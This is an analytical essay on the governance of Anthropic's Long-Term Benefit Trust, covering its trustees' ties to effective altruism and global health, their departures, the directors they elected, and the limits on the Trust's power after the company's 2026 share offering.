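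Robinson named four principles. Helping more people is better than helping fewer. People should try to find the truth rather than defend what they already believe. Those in need matter even if they are far away or very different from us, and he includes animals and future generations among them. Because time and money are limited, doing one good thing usually means giving up another.

Robinson argued that a movement built on these principles could change course as it learned. He cited a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. He also argued that people working on different problems could help each other, as when AI safety advocates asked animal welfare campaigners how to get companies to adopt voluntary standards. He worried that a community focused only on AI safety would be less able to handle other problems advanced AI might bring, such as how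 to govern a world with such systems or whether some of them could have feelings.

He accepted that the approach had costs. A scandal in one part of a connected movement can damage all the others, as happened with FTX, and a group that works on one problem can build more expertise in it than one that works on several.

In practice the Centre still gave AI more attention than any other cause. A third of the main-stage content at its 2023 conferences was not about any single cause. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future), 21% about global health and 15% about animal welfare. Existential risks therefore took up about 43% of all main-stage content. Robinson expected AI safety to keep the largest share, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

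Robinson explained that the Centre's staff tended to think existential risk was the most important problem, and that most of its money came from an Open Philanthropy team focused on risks from new technologies. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animals. The Centre also listened to experienced people in the movement, but he worried that this could become circular. If a survey of leaders favoured existential risk, the organisers might invite more people who worked on it to the next meeting, and the next survey would favour it even more.

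One reader complained that the principles were too vague to show what the Centre would do. Robinson replied that they were important and that other people had explained them at length. The complaint was fair on AI, at least. A conference could give existential risk 20% of its time or 80% and still fit all four principles, so the choice depended on the judgement of the staff and funders.

### How Robinson changed his mind

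In the same post, Robinson wrote that a friend had spent years trying and failing to interest him in AI safety. Even after he joined Open Philanthropy, he saw it as "a delusion of privileged tech bros in the Bay Area", whose theoretical worries made their own work seem important while poor people and caged animals suffered real harm.

Robinson changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people who shared his values. It mattered to him that they weren't just engineers hoping to get rich, and that many were vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. By August 2024 he took AI safety "very seriously" and was inclined to give AI much more weight than other existential risks. He also cared about AI safety for reasons unrelated to extinction. He hoped the Centre would help humanity manage advanced AI, but was still unsure how to compare causes.

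Robinson's position is clear but fairly general, and he published it on his own account, not through Anthropic. He said more about whom he had come to trust than about which arguments had persuaded him. Unlike Christiano, he gave no probability of disaster and did not describe how one might happen. He also did not say exactly when he changed his mind, so it is unclear how worried he already was when Anthropic chose him in 2023.

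### The departures of January 2026

Anthropic announced the departure of Bahl and Robinson in the same post that introduced Cuéllar, saying they had "concluded their terms." Both had joined in 2023, so each had served more than one of the Trust's one-year terms. Matheny and Christiano had left because of possible conflicts with their other work, but Anthropic did not cite such conflicts for Bahl and Robinson.

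In her farewell statement, Bahl said that serving had been a privilege and that she was impressed by how seriously Anthropic's leaders took safety and the benefit of society. Robinson said he admired the commitment of the company's leaders and trustees to both goals, and was impressed by how well that commitment had lasted as Anthropic grew. He said he was glad the company remained in the hands of people who cared deeply about its mission.

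Both were judging the company's leaders, and neither named a particular danger from AI. Their praise deserves some weight because they had watched those leaders for more than two years and held no shares in the company. But people rarely express doubts in a farewell statement that the company will publish, and neither gave an example of Anthropic putting safety ahead of its commercial interests.

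## Why did so many come from global health and effective altruism, and did it matter?

Anthropic did not explain why it chose so many trustees from these two fields, but its founders knew both fields well. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate a tenth of one's income, and he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. He once shared a house with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. At the time, Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

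The most likely explanation is that the founders wanted trustees who had no commercial motive and whose judgement they trusted, so they looked among people they already knew or admired.

### Two ways to count the ties

The number of trustees with ties to effective altruism depends on what counts as a tie. Under a strict definition, only those who had worked for an organisation at the centre of the movement, such as GiveWell, Open Philanthropy or Effective Ventures, had one. A broader definition also includes anyone who led an organisation that GiveWell or Open Philanthropy funded.

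| Trustee | Strict test | Broad test | Experience in global health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Yes (GiveWell) | Yes | Main career |
| Kanika Bahl | No | Yes (GiveWell funded Evidence Action) | Main career |
| Zach Robinson | Yes (Open Philanthropy, Effective Ventures) | Yes | Some, as a grant-maker |
| Paul Christiano | Yes (adviser to Open Philanthropy) | Yes | None |
| Jason Matheny | No | Yes (Open Philanthropy funded RAND) | Early career |
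| **Total** | **3 of 5** | **5 of 5** | **2 as a main career, 4 with some** |

Christiano is the doubtful case on the strict test because he advised Open Philanthropy but was not on its staff. If he is excluded, only Shah and Robinson pass.

All five trustees meet the broad test, but this proves less than it seems to. Open Philanthropy funds so much work on global health and AI safety that Anthropic would probably have struggled to find the head of a leading nonprofit in either field who had never taken its money. A grant is also weak evidence of what the recipient believes. One defender of Anthropic pointed out that a charity with Catholic donors is not necessarily Catholic. But the strict test misses Matheny, who reasoned in a 2007 paper on extinction much as the movement later did.

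### The case for choosing them

The Trust is meant to protect people whom AI will affect but who cannot bargain with Anthropic. Shah and Bahl had spent their careers working for people in a similar position, such as HIV patients too poor to interest drug companies. A trustee with that background should quickly notice whose interests a company has overlooked.

They had also worked in organisations that check whether good intentions produce good results. GiveWell exists to do this, and Evidence Action closed a programme partly because a trial went badly. People who believe in an AI company's mission can easily assume that what helps the company helps the world, and a trustee ought to ask them for evidence.

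Their independence from the AI industry is the best argument for them. Christiano and Matheny knew the most about AI and how governments might regulate it, but both left within eight months because of possible conflicts with their other work. Such conflicts are hard to avoid, since people who understand advanced AI tend to work for the companies that build it, the bodies that test it or the governments that regulate it. Running a health charity creates fewer of them, and Shah, Bahl and Robinson all served for more than two years.

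But these are mostly arguments for choosing people from global health, not from effective altruism in particular. The head of a large aid agency with no link to the movement would have had most of the same advantages.

### The case against

The trustees' organisations had close financial ties. GiveWell, where Shah had worked, directed donors to Bahl's charity. Open Philanthropy, where Robinson had worked, funded Matheny's RAND and later provided most of the money for the centre Robinson went on to run. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, as were Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, two other large funders of effective altruism.

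None of this breaks the rule against trustees holding shares, but people who have shared employers, funders and friends are likely to find the same arguments convincing and miss the same mistakes. That is a serious weakness in a group whose job is to notice what the founders have missed.

The trustees' organisations might also benefit if Anthropic did well. Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Given the founders' history, some of that money could go to charities like the ones Shah, Bahl and Robinson ran. In 2025 one member of the effective altruism movement guessed that people at Anthropic who were sympathetic to it held shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. A trustee who owned no stock could therefore still lead an organisation whose income might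 rise with the share price, a conflict that a ban on equity does not prevent. There is no evidence that this influenced any of the trustees.

Shah, Bahl and Robinson also had little experience with AI or with running large companies. This mattered less while Christiano was there to explain technical safety tests. After he left, the three of them were the only trustees for more than a year. They could ask Anthropic for information, but it is hard to know what to ask for in an unfamiliar field.

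When the boards of Effective Ventures announced that Robinson would lead the Centre for Effective Altruism, one member of the movement warned that his link to Anthropic could make it harder for others in effective altruism to criticise the company. They would also have preferred him to have weaker ties to Open Philanthropy, but were less sure about that. They thought highly of Robinson and, on balance, still considered him worth appointing.

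The worry was reasonable, because the Centre runs the movement's conferences and its main online forum. But harsh criticism of Anthropic kept appearing on that forum while Robinson was a trustee. Stein-Perlman argued there that the Trust might have no real power, and another writer accused the company's leaders of breaking their promises. Robinson's two roles did not silence the company's boldest critics, but they may have discouraged criticism from people who wanted a job or an invitation from the Centre. Outsiders could not have seen this.

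### The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's ties

When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was no expert on it, didn't identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism wasn't a theme of the organisation.

Many people in the movement were annoyed. One published a list of the company's ties to it, including the founders' history, the early investors and all three trustees then in office. The writer accepted that the Amodeis were free not to call themselves effective altruists, but thought it dishonest to suggest the ties were weak. Some readers took the remarks as a reason to trust the company less on matters with higher stakes.

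Others defended Amodei and Askell, pointing out that much of the evidence was more than ten years old and that people can care about doing good without belonging to a social movement. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave the most useful reply. The employee knew many colleagues who also identified that way, and thought the movement had far more influence at Anthropic than at almost any other large company, but far less than at an effective altruist organisation. The employee found the quotations misleading on their own and would not have said them, but added that journalists often pick out the most awkward thing someone has said. The employee also noted that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from within the movement.

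The employee's description seems about right. Amodei may well be sincere about her own identity, but her account left out a good deal. When she called the term outdated, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was one of only three people who could choose Anthropic's Trust-elected directors.

### Empty seats

If the trustees' background mattered, it should show in how they used their main power, choosing directors. They were slow to use it at first. They elected Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, in 2024. By that November they had the right to fill three seats, but Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, did not join until May 2025, and they left the third seat empty for the rest of that year.

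Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who had also worked in the Trump White House, joined the board in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who had chosen him, but loops concluded by elimination that the Trust had. Anthropic's statement that Vas Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's choices a majority supports this. The board then had seven members, so a majority required four, and only Liddell could have been the fourth.

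*The Trust*, an anonymous web page, dates Narasimhan's appointment to 14 April 2026. If that is right, Trust-elected directors became a majority of the board about seventeen months after they first could have, and the majority lasted less than seven weeks. According to loops, Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. That left three Trust-elected directors on a board of six, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties.

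The trustees were also slow to replace their own members. The Trust has not had all five since Matheny left.

| Date | Change | Trustees in office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| Mid-2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
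| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

The delays may be partly due to having three busy charity heads with few business contacts as trustees. But Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, when Shah was the only founding trustee left, so the problem continued after most of the original group had gone. The Trust is also a party to a private voting agreement, which loops noted could restrict whom it appoints. Without seeing the agreement, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was the trustees' fault.

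### The directors they chose

None of the directors the trustees elected came from effective altruism or specialized in AI safety. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan had all run large companies, and Liddell had managed the finances of two. The trustees seem to have looked for the business experience they lacked themselves.

This counts against the fear that trustees from one movement would fill the board with their friends. It also disappointed people who had hoped for directors with a record of worrying about AI. One critic looked for evidence that Hastings cared much about catastrophic risk and found none.

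The directors chosen by the Trust hold the board's main oversight jobs. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. Narasimhan's experience in medicine is relevant. Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product until the evidence satisfies a regulator. But he and Liddell have both had to learn about AI on the job.

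Shah credited Bahl and Robinson with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings. Bahl and Robinson had left before Liddell and Narasimhan joined. The later choices were much like the earlier ones, which suggests that the founding trustees' ties to effective altruism had little effect on the kind of director the Trust wanted.

### The later trustees

None of the four later trustees came from an organisation at the centre of effective altruism. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Cuéllar had helped lead a California working group on the most advanced AI models. Bernanke was chosen for his knowledge of how economies respond to disruption, and Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help Anthropic anticipate AI's effects on workers.

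Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology. Kahn reported that Stubbs uses AI in his research every day and has written about how to keep such research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question.

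These appointments gave the Trust more knowledge of government, economics and science, and made it less dependent on one movement. But no AI safety researcher has served as a trustee since Christiano left in April 2024, though Anthropic still listed AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise when it filed to sell shares in October 2026.

A trustee from outside the movement can also raise doubts about independence, as Cuéllar did when he left after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, and the rule against holding shares doesn't remove that incentive.

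### Safety policy and model releases

Much less is public about the trustees' advice than about their appointments. They are consulted on changes to the responsible scaling policy. They can also reportedly ask for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular safety briefings. The trustees are not known to have delayed a model or opposed a change to the policy.

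Critics say that Anthropic weakened the policy over time, for example by dropping a commitment to define the next level of safeguards before training models at the current level. Christiano praised a commitment of this kind in 2023, but he left the Trust before Anthropic dropped it. It is not publicly known whether the remaining trustees objected.

The trustees' silence doesn't show whether they influenced the company. They may have given private advice that prevented mistakes nobody heard about, or they may have gone along with whatever the company wanted.

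### What better trustees could not have fixed

Some of the Trust's weaknesses would have remained even if all five trustees had been experts on AI. The share offering of November 2026 left the Trust with the right to elect four of seven directors, but it can freely choose only three. Ortutay reported that the trustees need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth, and that the founders were likely to control that committee, which includes Daniela Amodei.

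If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the matter, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. This is probably what Mowshowitz meant when he wrote that the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust. The committee can also refuse to let the trustees remove that director without alleging misconduct. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the board might not be able to remove a majority of it.

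The other three seats depend on the general shareholder vote. A company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of that vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Going into the offering, the Amodeis and the investor Yasmin Razavi held these three seats, while Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan held three of the four controlled by the Trust. The fourth was vacant, as was one of the five places on the Trust.

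Shareholders can change the Trust by supermajority, a power Morley and colleagues called a failsafe that protects stockholders. They said the required share would grow over time as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman worried that if the threshold were low enough, a few big investors could abolish the Trust just when it was about to cost them money.

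That danger now looks smaller, at least from Amazon and Google. Zinner reported that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, both in shares that carry no general vote. If the supermajority depends on that vote, outside investors can't reach it without the founders. But loops found no rule in the charter that lets shareholders override the Trust, so the override rule is probably in the Trust's own agreement, which might count shares differently. Bilanz reported that the Trust's terms were still undisclosed on 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed for the offering.

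The trustees' judgement may matter more later than it has so far. The founders will lose their extra votes once most of them have left, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. He thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.
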